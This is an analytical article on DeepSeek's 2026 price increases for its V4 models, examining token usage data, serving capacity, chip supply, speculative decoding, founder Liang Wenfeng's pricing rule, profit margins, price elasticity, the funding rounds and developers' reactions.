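The largest reported figure comes from OpenCode, one of the coding agents that work with V4. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reported that V4-Flash processed 8 trillion tokens there on 1 August, the day after the official release. Developers paid for 3 trillion of these and used the other 5 trillion in free trials. Free use also takes up computing capacity, but it doesn't show how much developers would have used if they had to pay.

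The 8 trillion figure also overstates computation, because OpenCode's *Model Data* (2026) counts cached tokens along with new input, output and reasoning. OpenCode's *deepseek-v4-flash-dsv4-flash-final-rnaovd* (2026) shows that 94 per cent of the input to one V4-Flash deployment came from the cache between July and late August. At that rate, about half a trillion of the 8 trillion tokens needed full processing.

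OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through a single account, ranked V4-Flash first for the week of 27 July to 2 August, with 7.22 trillion tokens. That was 56 per cent more than the 4.63 trillion that Digital Today reported for June. OpenRouter listed the official version separately, and TechNode noted that it was also in the top six, although it had been out for only three days of that week.

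Vercel, a US cloud company, runs a similar service. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that V4-Flash was the service's most-used model in July, with nearly a fifth of all tokens, 70 per cent more than the next model. The figures end on 31 July, so almost all of that traffic came before the official release. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens grew from under 1 per cent in April to a quarter in July. On OpenRouter, its share rose from 5 per cent in the early spring to nearly 20 per cent by the start of June, and OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* attributes most of that growth to agents. The official V4-Flash therefore added to demand that had been rising quickly for three months.

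These figures don't measure the load on DeepSeek's own machines, because V4's weights are open and services like these can also send V4 requests to other hosts. The rankings also leave out the many customers who connect to DeepSeek directly. Ollama, which also offers the model, said the official V4-Flash was its fastest-growing model ever by tokens used, according to TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026). Ollama was adding capacity in the United States and Europe as a result, but this growth strained its own servers, not DeepSeek's. DeepSeek later reported about 92 trillion tokens a day on its own API for 4 November, according to Amplifying (2026), but by then it had a cheaper model.

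### How a model service runs out of capacity

A chip that runs a language model works on many requests at once. Its memory holds the model's parameters, which all the requests share, and a KV cache for each request in progress. The parameters take up a fixed amount of memory, so the space left over determines how many requests fit. If 100 gigabytes are left and the average request's cache takes up one gigabyte, the chip can handle 100 requests at a time, but only about 50 if customers start sending conversations twice as long.

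Memory can therefore run out while the chip still has computing power to spare. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University, reports that this often happened on DeepSeek's V4 servers. Cache space often limited how many requests a server could process together, and the number stayed well below what was needed to use the chips' full computing power. The paper also lists available traffic as a limit, so some machines were at times short of work. These findings don't rule out a shortage in August, because the measurements come from the preview models and a server that is half empty at night can still be full at ten in the morning.

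Suppose a server can process 100 requests at once and each takes 20 seconds, so that it finishes five requests a second. If six arrive every second, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has to wait two minutes, and after 50 minutes it has to wait ten. Demand only 20 per cent above capacity makes the service almost unusable within an hour. According to DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation*, the company keeps the connection open while a customer waits, but closes it if processing has not started after ten minutes.

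DeepSeek also limits how many requests each account can have open at once, to 500 for V4-Pro and 2,500 for V4-Flash. It rejects requests above the limit with error code 429. A request counts towards the limit from when the customer sends it until the answer is complete, so customers can complete fewer requests when the service is slow. A customer with 500 V4-Pro requests open completes 25 a second if each takes 20 seconds, but about eight a second if congestion stretches each to a minute.

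APIYI (2026), which resells access to DeepSeek's models, wrote that a reseller easily reaches these limits during business hours because it combines the traffic of hundreds or thousands of customers. APIYI sends the overflow to BytePlus and Alibaba Cloud, which charge it more than DeepSeek does. DeepSeek doesn't charge for raising an account's limit, but the customer has to apply. APIYI concluded that approval and computing power, rather than price, limit access to DeepSeek.

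APIYI had an interest in stressing the shortage, since it was explaining to customers why it would charge them the peak rate all day. The account limits are weak evidence of a shortage because they show how DeepSeek divides its capacity among customers, but not how much it has in total. DeepSeek still listed the same two limits in late October, after it had replaced V4-Flash with a cheaper model.

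### How a peak price frees capacity

A company needs enough machines for its busiest hour, so some of them sit idle for the rest of the day, and it can't save that unused capacity for later. If customers move some of their work from busy hours to quiet ones, the same machines can serve more people. Charging more at peak hours gives customers a reason to do this.

A hypothetical service can handle 100,000 requests an hour. Customers send 100,000 an hour during seven peak hours and 40,000 an hour during the other 17, so the service has no room for new customers at peak hours, although 60 per cent of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. If a higher peak price led customers to postpone a quarter of their peak-hour work, 175,000 requests a day would move to the quiet period, adding about 10,300 an hour.

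| | Before | After customers postpone work | With a third more customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per peak hour | 100,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Requests per off-peak hour | 40,000 | 50,300 | 67,100 |
| Requests per day | 1,380,000 | 1,380,000 | 1,840,000 |
| Share of daily capacity in use | 57.5% | 57.5% | 76.7% |

The service can now take on a third more customers without buying more machines, provided the new customers spread their work in the same way.

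Customers will postpone a job if the savings are worth the delay. A company that wants V4-Pro to sort a million old support tickets can run the job overnight and pay half the peak price. Other jobs that can wait include translating an archive, testing a new version of a product on thousands of sample questions, and running a long coding task that a developer starts before going home. A customer-support chat can't wait until evening, nor can a coding assistant whose user is at the screen. APIYI expected only offline batch work to move to off-peak hours, because DeepSeek's peak hours coincide with the Chinese working day. The quarter in the example is therefore an assumption, and the true share could be much smaller for a service whose customers mostly run chatbots.

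Customers also have to see the price difference to respond to it. APIYI's customers do not see it, because APIYI charges them the peak rate at all hours. It told them rescheduling their jobs would save them nothing.

The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) compared the June plan to Uber's surge pricing. The comparison fits the August prices less well because they also rose outside peak hours.

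A shortage can explain the higher off-peak prices only if DeepSeek's capacity was also heavily used at night, unlike that of the service in the example. This is possible, because the working day in the Americas falls entirely within DeepSeek's off-peak hours, and DeepSeek may have wanted the chips at night to train its own models. However, the later weekend discount suggests that it had spare capacity at weekends.

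### The supply of chips

DeepSeek could have met more of the demand with more chips, but it has had trouble getting them. US export controls prevent Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China, and separate controls on chipmaking equipment have limited Huawei's production of Ascend chips, as ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* explains. In October, Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

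Export controls were only one cause of the scarcity, because computing power was short worldwide. Fortune reported in April that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited usage to manage demand. At the start of July, The Next Web reported that Amazon had recently raised its prices for renting chips during a memory shortage. These reports do not show what DeepSeek itself was paying for computing power.

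DeepSeek was counting on Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips to ease its shortage of computing capacity. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* gives a 2026 target of about 750,000 chips in the 950 series. TrendForce, citing EE Times China, gives about 600,000 of the older Ascend 910C and a total Ascend capacity of 1.6 million units for the year. These figures are production plans, not deliveries, and DeepSeek had to compete for the chips with cloud companies and other AI developers. In August, V4-Pro's price rose instead of falling. Late or insufficient supplies of Ascend chips could explain the increase, but DeepSeek did not give this as its reason.

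On 1 December, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek said the chips were already handling large volumes of live traffic, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026). Over two hours that day, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds.

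The Ascend chips responded quickly but handled much less work than a competing chip. CFi.CN's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026; roughly, "DeepSeek's use of Ascend reaches scale") puts the Ascend 950DT's throughput at 33 per cent of the competitor's for reading input and 42 per cent for generating output. DeepSeek would therefore need about three Ascend chips to match one competing chip on input, and between two and three on output.

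Income per chip shows a similar gap. At off-peak prices, DeepSeek took in 117.9 yuan an hour per Ascend chip and 318.1 yuan per chip on the comparison platform, according to CFi.CN's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) (roughly, "Ascend 950DT takes on DeepSeek's traffic"). The Ascend figure is lower because each chip processed fewer tokens, but the article mistakenly presents this lower income as a cost advantage.

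"Large volumes" could mean most of V4.1-Flash's traffic or a small part of it. Shan and Patel did not expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology until 2027 or 2028. So by August 2026, Ascend chips had probably done little to relieve the shortage.

### Getting more output from the same chips

DeepSeek had also been trying to get more from the chips it already had. DSpark, the method Cheng and colleagues describe, is a form of speculative decoding, which lets the full model check several guessed tokens at once. DeepSeek's previous system, MTP-1, guessed only one token ahead. Longer guesses save more time when they are right, but on a busy server every wrong guess uses capacity that could have served another customer.

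DSpark guesses five tokens in one pass. If it guessed each one independently, it could mix up two phrases that both fit, such as "of course" and "no problem", and produce "of problem". To prevent this, a second, very small stage adjusts each guess to the one before it. DSpark then estimates how likely each guess is to pass the full model's check. The full model discards everything after the first wrong guess, so these probabilities multiply. If three guesses have chances of 90, 80 and 50 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones were right, the third has a 36 per cent chance of being kept (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5).

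A scheduler uses these probabilities to choose how many guesses to check for each customer. It tries to maximize the server's total output:

tokens per second = expected tokens accepted per step × steps per second

Checking more guesses gets more tokens accepted but makes each step slower on a busy server. When the server has spare capacity, the scheduler will check a guess that has a 36 per cent chance of being accepted, but under heavy load it drops that guess and keeps the more likely ones.

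In DeepSeek's tests on live traffic, DSpark raised the servers' total output by 51 per cent compared with MTP-1 when each V4-Flash user had to receive at least 80 tokens a second. For V4-Pro, the gain was 52 per cent at 35 tokens a second. With total output held constant, users got their answers 60 to 85 per cent faster on V4-Flash and 57 to 78 per cent faster on V4-Pro. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report on another team's 285-billion-parameter model, also reports that DSpark was faster than a three-token version of the older method on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek kept DSpark in its September model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

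A 51 per cent gain in output does not mean that DeepSeek could serve 51 per cent more customers. DSpark speeds up writing answers but not reading prompts, which make up most of an agent's tokens. It also needs memory of its own because it increases V4-Flash from 284 to 304 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. The scheduler also checks fewer guesses as load increases, so the gain is probably smaller at the busiest hours, when DeepSeek most needs the capacity.

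DeepSeek had been using DSpark since about two weeks after the April preview, so it already had the extra capacity before the 22 July outage and the August price increase. The Next Web described DSpark as a way to ease the strain and said DeepSeek had presented it just before the news of peak pricing.

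## DeepSeek's costs, profit margin and pricing rule

DeepSeek may have raised its prices because it was short of computing power, or because it had been charging too little. Charging too little could mean that the old prices didn't cover its costs, or only that customers would have paid more. Reported profit margins and founder Liang Wenfeng's account of his pricing both suggest that DeepSeek was already making a large profit on each token it sold and knew it could charge more.

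### What Liang told investors

According to *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026), Liang explained DeepSeek's prices on 20 May 2026 in an online meeting for investors in the company's first outside funding round. A transcript began circulating on the Chinese internet two months later. Yicai reported on it on 23 July (The Standard, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*).

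The fullest account is a Chinese PDF hosted by the investment site Gelonghui, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* (roughly, "full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"). The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates only the questions and answers, so it omits Liang's opening talk, where he discussed prices. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the Chinese transcript, and it has obvious speech-recognition errors. It is probably genuine, though, because Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused the next funding round, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, and he would have had less reason to do that over a forgery.

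In the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek set API prices so that equipment bought at market prices would pay for itself in about ten months. He called this a reasonable profit and said the current models already met the standard. He added that a company seeking the largest profit would charge more, because customers would use about the same number of tokens whether he halved or doubled the price, so doubling it would nearly double his revenue. He also saw room for further cuts but little point in them, since everyone could already afford the models.

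He also gave a strategic reason for restraint, arguing that a company that tries to keep a large share of the gains from AI will lose to one that is content with less.

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had priced one model high because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter of that. He didn't name the model, but his description matches V4-Pro. He also said that demand, not computing power, would ultimately limit revenue from business customers. That fits poorly with a shortage of computing power severe enough to require much higher prices three months later, although use of V4-Flash grew quickly in the meantime.

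### The ten-month rule as a formula

Liang's rule can be written as:

price per token = equipment cost ÷ tokens served in the payback period + running cost per token

The number of tokens served depends on how busy the machines are:

tokens served = monthly capacity × share of capacity in use × months in the payback period

Suppose a server costs $300,000 and could process 200 billion tokens a month if it were always busy. It is busy half the time, and electricity and space cost $3,000 a month. In ten months it processes a trillion tokens. The equipment then adds $0.30 to the price of each million tokens and the running costs add $0.03. These numbers are invented, and they treat all tokens as if they had one price, but they show how the result moves:

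| Illustrative case | Equipment, per million tokens | Running cost, per million tokens | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300,000 server, busy 50% of the time | $0.30 | $0.03 | $0.33 |
| Same server, busy 75% of the time | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.22 |
| Same server, busy 25% of the time | $0.60 | $0.06 | $0.66 |
| $600,000 server, busy 50% of the time | $0.60 | $0.03 | $0.63 |

If the first server lasts five years, its owner breaks even at $0.08 per million tokens. A price of $0.33 is therefore well above cost, but a seller who wants to break even within ten months would need to charge at least that much.

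Liang said that a ten-month payback meant roughly a sixfold profit. Equipment that lasts five years, the lifetime he gave for Nvidia chips, would bring in six times its cost, so strictly the profit would be five times the cost. He said Huawei's chips last three years at most, which would lower the income multiple to 3.6.

If DeepSeek's machines and traffic had stayed the same, the August prices would have broken the rule, because even customers with constant traffic paid about two to three times as much as before for uncached input and output. If the price in the first row of the table only doubled, the server would pay for itself in less than five months.

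The rule would justify doubling prices only if new equipment cost about twice as much for the same work or stood idle far more of the time. A shortage of capacity implies that the machines were busier, which lowers the price under the rule, so more expensive equipment is the more plausible explanation. Liang said Nvidia chips were expensive and hard to find, and that he would pay a premium for them. He would also accept Huawei systems at twice the price of Nvidia systems with the same performance. DeepSeek has not said that it based its August prices on the cost of buying Huawei machines, but if it did, a ten-month payback could give roughly the increase that customers saw.

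### Whether the old prices were below cost

DeepSeek's API had a gross margin of 82.9 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, before the price increase. Zhang Yaqi, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* (roughly, "DeepSeek's API margin reaches 82.9%"), attributes the figure to two people who spoke to The Information, a US technology news site. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service. At that margin, customers paid 5.8 times what it cost to serve them, close to Liang's six.

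DeepSeek reported a similar ratio in early 2025, when it published figures for one day of running its V3 and R1 models. It put the cost at $87,072, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip, which implies about 1,800 chips running all day. At its list prices, the traffic would have earned $562,027, or 6.5 times the cost. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* notes that actual revenue was substantially lower, partly because DeepSeek charged for only some of its services.

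The old prices therefore covered the cost of serving customers. The company as a whole still lost about 715 million yuan in the same seven months, on revenue of about 475 million. Its overall gross margin was 44.6 per cent, much lower than the API's, and the free app probably accounts for most of the gap. If nearly all revenue came from the API, as Zhang Yaqi reported in September, then serving paying customers cost about 81 million yuan and the rest of the cost of sales was about 182 million. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts the margin on "model sales" at more than 50 per cent by July, which is lower than the API figure but still well above break-even.

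Gross margin also leaves out research and the training of new models. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in those seven months, compared with about 1.2 billion in all of 2025. ifeng's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan and spent 11 billion on computing") warns against subtracting the spending from the revenue to find the loss. The spending figure includes chips and other equipment bought outright, whose cost a company normally spreads over several years.

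This spending is the best argument that the old prices were too low by DeepSeek's own standard. Zhang Yaqi reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* (roughly, "DeepSeek's annualised revenue passes $1 billion") that DeepSeek uses less than 30 per cent of its computing power to run models for users and the rest to train new ones. If the 11 billion yuan was divided the same way, up to 3.3 billion went on serving users, and recovering that in ten months would take up to 330 million yuan a month. In July, revenue was running at about 250 million a month. But DeepSeek could also have closed that gap by selling more tokens at the old prices as the new machines came into use. Liang had said in May that many of them had yet to arrive.

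Despite the shortage, DeepSeek could have served more customers by taking chips away from training. Liang considers better models far more valuable than API sales, so he may weigh each sale against the research the same chips could have done. Gross margin doesn't include the value of that lost research, which could justify a price far above six times the accounting cost.

Liang saw a limit to how much DeepSeek could charge, because other companies can host its open models. He said these companies could not match DeepSeek's price at a sixfold profit, but a host with twenty times the costs could undercut a seller that wanted a hundredfold profit. A price two to four times higher would be roughly 12 to 23 times DeepSeek's cost, which would give competitors much more room to undercut it.

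### How usage responds to price

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use that follows a one per cent change in price. It is normally negative, since people buy less of something when it costs more. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a one per cent price increase reduces use by half a per cent. For large changes, if the elasticity stays the same throughout:

new use ÷ old use = (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity

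Revenue is price times use, so a fourfold price increase has these effects:

| Elasticity | Use afterwards | Revenue afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 4 times as much |
| −0.25 | 71% | 2.8 times as much |
| −0.5 | 50% | Twice as much |
| −1 | 25% | Unchanged |
| −1.5 | 12.5% | Half as much |

DeepSeek gains even if the price elasticity of demand is −1, because it earns the same revenue from a quarter of the tokens and can use the spare machines for something else. At −0.5, it would double its revenue and free half of the computing power it uses for paying customers.

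Liang's remark implies an elasticity close to zero, but only between half the May price and double it. In August, V4-Pro's output price at peak hours rose to 4.5 times its old level, well outside that range. Customers who don't notice a bill rising from $10 to $20 may still look for another model when it rises to $45. Liang's experience with changing V4's prices was also limited to price cuts.

### Revenue and usage after 17 August

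The available revenue figures suggest that use did not collapse after the price increase. In July, The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $400 million to $500 million. By 24 September it had reached $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*, which attributes the growth to the price increase and the models' continued popularity.

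According to Zhang Yaqi, Liang himself gave investors the new figure and told them that DeepSeek had not lost customers by charging 2.3 to 4.5 times as much. He was asking these investors for money, so he had reason to play down any harm from the increase. Customers who stayed may also have reduced their usage.

The revenue figures allow a rough estimate of how far paid use fell. If revenue doubled while the average price rose 2.3 times, use fell to 87 per cent of its earlier level, for an elasticity of about −0.17. If the average price rose 4.5 times, use fell to 44 per cent, for an elasticity of about −0.54. At either elasticity, a price increase raises revenue. These estimates are uncertain because the multiples Liang quoted match V4-Pro's output price, while the average across all charges depends on how much cached input customers sent and which model they used.

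The estimate also assumes that nothing else changed, and several things did:

- Demand had been growing quickly since April. Without the increase, use would probably have been higher in September than in July, so customers may have responded more strongly than the estimate suggests.
- The official V4-Pro had only just come out, and a better model attracts use even at a higher price.
- On 10 September DeepSeek introduced a cheaper model, V4.1-Flash. If the $1 billion figure includes revenue from after that date, the average price had risen by less and use had held up better.

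The timing is unclear from Sacra's monthly figures for annualised revenue, which were $450 million in July, $500 million in August and $1 billion in September. DeepSeek charged the new prices for 15 of August's 31 days. If use had stayed at its July level and the average price had doubled, August's annualised revenue would have been about $670 million. So either customers cut their use sharply in late August, or the $500 million figure dates from before the increase.

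Token counts from services such as OpenRouter and Vercel can't reliably show how customers responded to DeepSeek's new prices. A customer who switches from DeepSeek to a cheaper host of V4-Flash still counts as a V4-Flash user, so DeepSeek could lose many customers while the total stays stable. The end of a free trial, such as the one on OpenCode, could also lower the counts and look like a response to the new prices.

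### The funding rounds

DeepSeek changed its prices several times in 2026 while it was raising money:

| Date in 2026 | Funding | Prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20–22 May | Liang briefs investors in the first round | DeepSeek makes V4-Pro's 75% cut permanent |
| June | First round closes | DeepSeek announces a plan for peak pricing |
| Late July | Liang reportedly pauses the second round after the leak | |
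| 6–7 August | News reports say the second round has resumed | DeepSeek warns of a significant increase |
| 17 August | | New prices take effect |
| 24 September | News reports say Liang has told investors of $1 billion in annualised revenue | |
| 30 October | News reports give the size of the second round | |

*DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported the end of the first funding round on 16 June. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, contributed about 10 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan raised, according to *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (JRJ, 2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek's annualised revenue passes $1 billion, with a second round due by the end of October"). TMTPost reported that the second round had resumed by 7 August, one day after DeepSeek's price warning, at a valuation of 500 billion yuan.

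Given the timing, DeepSeek may have raised prices to appeal to investors. It was also preparing to list its shares, and Rai pointed out that Liang would have to balance investors' expectations for the first time. In the May transcript, Liang had said that API revenue of a billion dollars would probably cover all the company's expenses. The price increase helped bring annualised revenue to that level just as he was asking for more money.

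But DeepSeek made V4-Pro's price cut permanent two days after Liang spoke to the investors, so it didn't need high prices in May to raise money. The first-round investors also couldn't force him to raise prices later. All of them except a state AI fund put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and got no votes in DeepSeek. Some second-round investors also cared more about DeepSeek's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a person can) than about its current cash flow, according to ifeng, which cites the Chinese magazine Caijing.

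The extra revenue from the price increase doesn't seem to have raised investors' valuation of DeepSeek much. On 30 October TMTPost reported that the second round had raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, investors valued DeepSeek at 510 billion yuan without it, only 2 per cent more than the figure reported in early August, before customers had paid the new prices.

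## What happened to developers' bills and how they responded

DeepSeek raised individual charges by 1.5 to 12 times, but a developer's bill combines all three charges. The bill's overall increase is the average of the three increases, weighted by each charge's share of the old bill.

Take an agent that sends 100 million input tokens, 90 per cent of them cached, and generates 2 million output tokens:

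| Charge | Tokens | Before 17 August | Peak | Off-peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4-Pro, cached input | 90 million | $0.33 | $3.96 | $1.98 |
| V4-Pro, uncached input | 10 million | $4.35 | $13.20 | $6.60 |
| V4-Pro, output | 2 million | $1.74 | $7.92 | $3.96 |
| V4-Pro, total | 102 million | $6.42 | $25.08 | $12.54 |
| V4-Flash, total | 102 million | $2.21 | $8.30 | $4.15 |

At peak hours the work cost 3.9 times as much as before on V4-Pro and 3.8 times as much on V4-Flash. Off-peak, it cost nearly twice as much on either model.

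At peak hours, the bill rose by $18.66. Uncached input added the most, $8.85, even though it had the smallest percentage increase. The twelvefold rise in V4-Pro's cached price accounts for less than a fifth of the extra charge, because cached input had made up only 5 per cent of the old bill.

Real customers use a similar mix of tokens. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) tracks the requests that DeepSeek serves through OpenRouter. In late November, 86.9 per cent of V4-Pro's input tokens came from the cache, and output was 3.8 per cent of all tokens. With those proportions, the peak bill would also have been 3.9 times the old one.

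### Who paid most

The next table changes only the share of input that comes from the cache, and compares the old prices with the new peak prices.

| Input cached | V4-Pro before | V4-Pro peak | Multiple | V4-Flash before | V4-Flash peak | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $45.24 | $139.92 | 3.1 | $14.56 | $46.64 | 3.2 |
| 50% | $23.67 | $76.12 | 3.2 | $7.70 | $25.34 | 3.3 |
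| 90% | $6.42 | $25.08 | 3.9 | $2.21 | $8.30 | 3.8 |
| 99% | $2.53 | $13.60 | 5.4 | $0.98 | $4.47 | 4.6 |

The percentage increase was largest for developers who had arranged their prompts to make the most use of caching. With 99 per cent of the input cached, a V4-Pro bill rose more than fivefold at peak hours. The 50-step coding job from the first section, with about 97 per cent of its input cached, went from 7.5 cents to 37 cents. The dollar increase was larger for developers who cached less. A developer with no caching paid almost $95 more, compared with $11 more for one who used the same number of tokens with 99 per cent cached.

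A service that runs around the clock pays a mixture of the two rates. Since 23 August, 35 of the week's 168 hours have been peak hours, so the V4-Pro workload costs on average:

(35 × $25.08 + 133 × $12.54) ÷ 168 = $15.15

That is 2.4 times the old price. The V4-Flash average is $5.01, or 2.3 times the old price.

### Peak hours outside China

The peak hours correspond to the Chinese office day, so a team's bill also depended on where it worked. This table uses summer times for a team that spreads the V4-Pro workload evenly over a weekday from 9:00 to 17:00 local time.

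| City | Peak hours, local time | Peak hours between 9:00 and 17:00 | Cost of the workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 18:00–21:00, 23:00–03:00 | 0 | $12.54 |
| New York | 21:00–00:00, 02:00–06:00 | 0 | $12.54 |
| London | 02:00–05:00, 07:00–11:00 | 2 | $15.68 |
| Berlin | 03:00–06:00, 08:00–12:00 | 3 | $17.24 |
| Mumbai | 06:30–09:30, 11:30–15:30 | 4.5 | $19.59 |
| Beijing | 09:00–12:00, 14:00–18:00 | 6 | $21.95 |

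American teams never paid the peak rate during their working day, while a team in Berlin paid it all morning. China doesn't change its clocks, so in winter the peak hours start an hour earlier, local time, in the American and European cities.

The weekend off-peak period also shifts with the time zone. In New York in summer, it runs from 6:00 on Friday to 21:00 on Sunday, when Monday's first peak period begins in Beijing.

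### What developers said

Chinese developers began arguing about the increase as soon as DeepSeek warned of it on 6 August. The AI blogger Digital Life Khazix wrote that DeepSeek had been cheap enough for developers to run agents seriously and build products on them. He thought the increase was entirely reasonable given the cost of training and running models, but it still felt like a betrayal. Li (2026) quoted his post the next day in the magazine China Entrepreneur, in *DeepSeek涨价后，用户还能买账吗？* (roughly, "Will users still buy DeepSeek after the price rise?"). Within hours, before commenters had seen the new prices, the post had drawn hundreds of comments, many asking how far prices would go and what else people could use.

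After the price list came out, complaints were mainly about V4-Pro. A developer whom Liu quoted on 13 August said the model now cost the same as comparable models and was no longer good value at the peak price.

Other users blamed the price increase on a shortage of capacity. InfoQ's *涨价30倍仍是最便宜的模型，DeepSeek可能有这个底气* (roughly, "Still the cheapest model after a thirtyfold increase"), written before the new prices took effect, quotes a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. He thought V4-Flash had been such good value that people in China and the West had together overloaded the servers. He saw little sense in a peak price, since quiet hours in one region were busy hours in the other. An OpenCode engineer who posts as dax also guessed that DeepSeek was trying to reduce excess load rather than stop losing money.

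The most detailed English-language account of the reaction is *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Reddit Field Report* (2026), in which Tabbit, a company that makes an AI browser, summarizes a Reddit thread from 14 August. The original poster called the higher cached price "brutal" for long conversations. The top comment, with 219 points, read "Have already shifted away… DS4 is good but when cheap". The commenter now used Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, for repetitive work, and more expensive models from Anthropic and OpenAI for planning and review.

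Tabbit calls this a consensus and concludes that users were keeping V4-Pro for planning and review, but the evidence it gives doesn't support that. The top commenter had given planning and review to other companies' models and seems to have dropped V4-Pro altogether. Tabbit also could not recheck the original thread. The comments were written before the new prices took effect, so these users were reacting to the announced prices and had not yet been billed at them.

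### Ways to reduce the bill

Companies that sell access to V4 advised customers on saving money. The reseller APIYI recommended using V4-Flash unless V4-Pro was necessary, keeping answers short and treating caching as mandatory. DeepSeek suggested low reasoning effort for simple tasks, high for everyday agent work and max only for complex tasks. It announced these settings for both models together with the new prices.

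The table shows the savings for the V4-Pro workload above if lower effort halves the output and better-arranged prompts raise the cached share to 95 per cent.

| Change | Cost | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (V4-Pro at peak hours) | $25.08 | |
| Half as much output | $21.12 | 16% |
| 95% of input cached | $18.70 | 25% |
| Move the work off-peak | $12.54 | 50% |
| Use V4-Flash at peak hours | $8.30 | 67% |
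| Use V4-Flash off-peak | $4.15 | 83% |

Only the last option costs less than the $6.42 the work cost on V4-Pro before the increase. A developer who stayed on V4-Pro and made the first three changes together would still have paid $7.37. A developer who switched to the smaller model but had to work at peak hours paid 29 per cent more than V4-Pro had cost a few days earlier.

Some of these savings can disappear in practice, because a smaller model, or one that reasons less, may fail more often and have to repeat the work. APIYI reported that the official V4-Flash beat V4-Pro on all five agent benchmarks it measured, but it compared V4-Flash with the April preview of V4-Pro, not the official version.

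There is little evidence that developers followed the advice on effort and caching. Neither Liu nor Tabbit gives an example of anyone who rewrote prompts or turned the effort down.

### What developers did

In *A clock for DeepSeek's time-of-day pricing* (2026), a developer who uses V4-Pro every day wrote that he queued non-urgent jobs for the cheaper hours and that his bill dropped by half. The saving is measured against the peak rate, so those jobs still cost more than before August. He was tired of converting DeepSeek's hours from UTC, so he built a web page that shows whether the peak rate applies now and when it next changes in the visitor's time zone.

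*DeepSeek peak/off-peak price clock* also links to OpenCode Go, a flat-rate subscription that includes both V4 models, for visitors who would "rather not watch the clock". When someone subscribes through the link, they and the page's developer each get $5.

Vantage's daily counts show a much larger change. They are more useful here than rankings by model because they cover only the requests that DeepSeek itself served through OpenRouter, so they no longer count a customer who moved to another host of V4-Flash.

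| Period in 2026 | Average tokens a day |
| --- | --- |
| July | 354 billion |
| 3–9 August | 418 billion |
| 10–16 August | 525 billion |
| 17–23 August | 272 billion |
| 24–30 August | 349 billion |

DeepSeek's traffic from OpenRouter fell by 48 per cent in the first week of the new prices. The week before had been unusually busy, perhaps because developers were trying the official V4-Pro or finishing work at the old prices, but the new level was also 23 per cent below the July average. Traffic partly recovered the following week because of two days, 26 August, when DeepSeek served 876 billion tokens, and 27 August, when it served 549 billion. It served 193 billion on 28 August. Swings that large suggest that a few big customers can move the total.

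The fall shows that price mattered to OpenRouter customers, but it does not show where they went. They may have changed hosts, changed models or done less work, and OpenRouter can also send requests to other hosts itself. These customers probably react to prices more than companies that connect to DeepSeek directly, because they can switch models without opening a new account. They are also a small part of DeepSeek's business. On 4 November, DeepSeek served 3.29 trillion tokens through OpenRouter, under 4 per cent of the roughly 92 trillion it reported for its whole API that day. Usage on OpenRouter can therefore fall by half without contradicting Liang's statement to investors that DeepSeek had kept its customers.

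### How developers received the weekend discount

DeepSeek announced the weekend discount on 22 August. The developer of the price clock updated his page the same day and remarked that the company had changed its rules barely a week after introducing them. The change gave him continuous off-peak pricing from Friday afternoon to Monday morning, Indian time.

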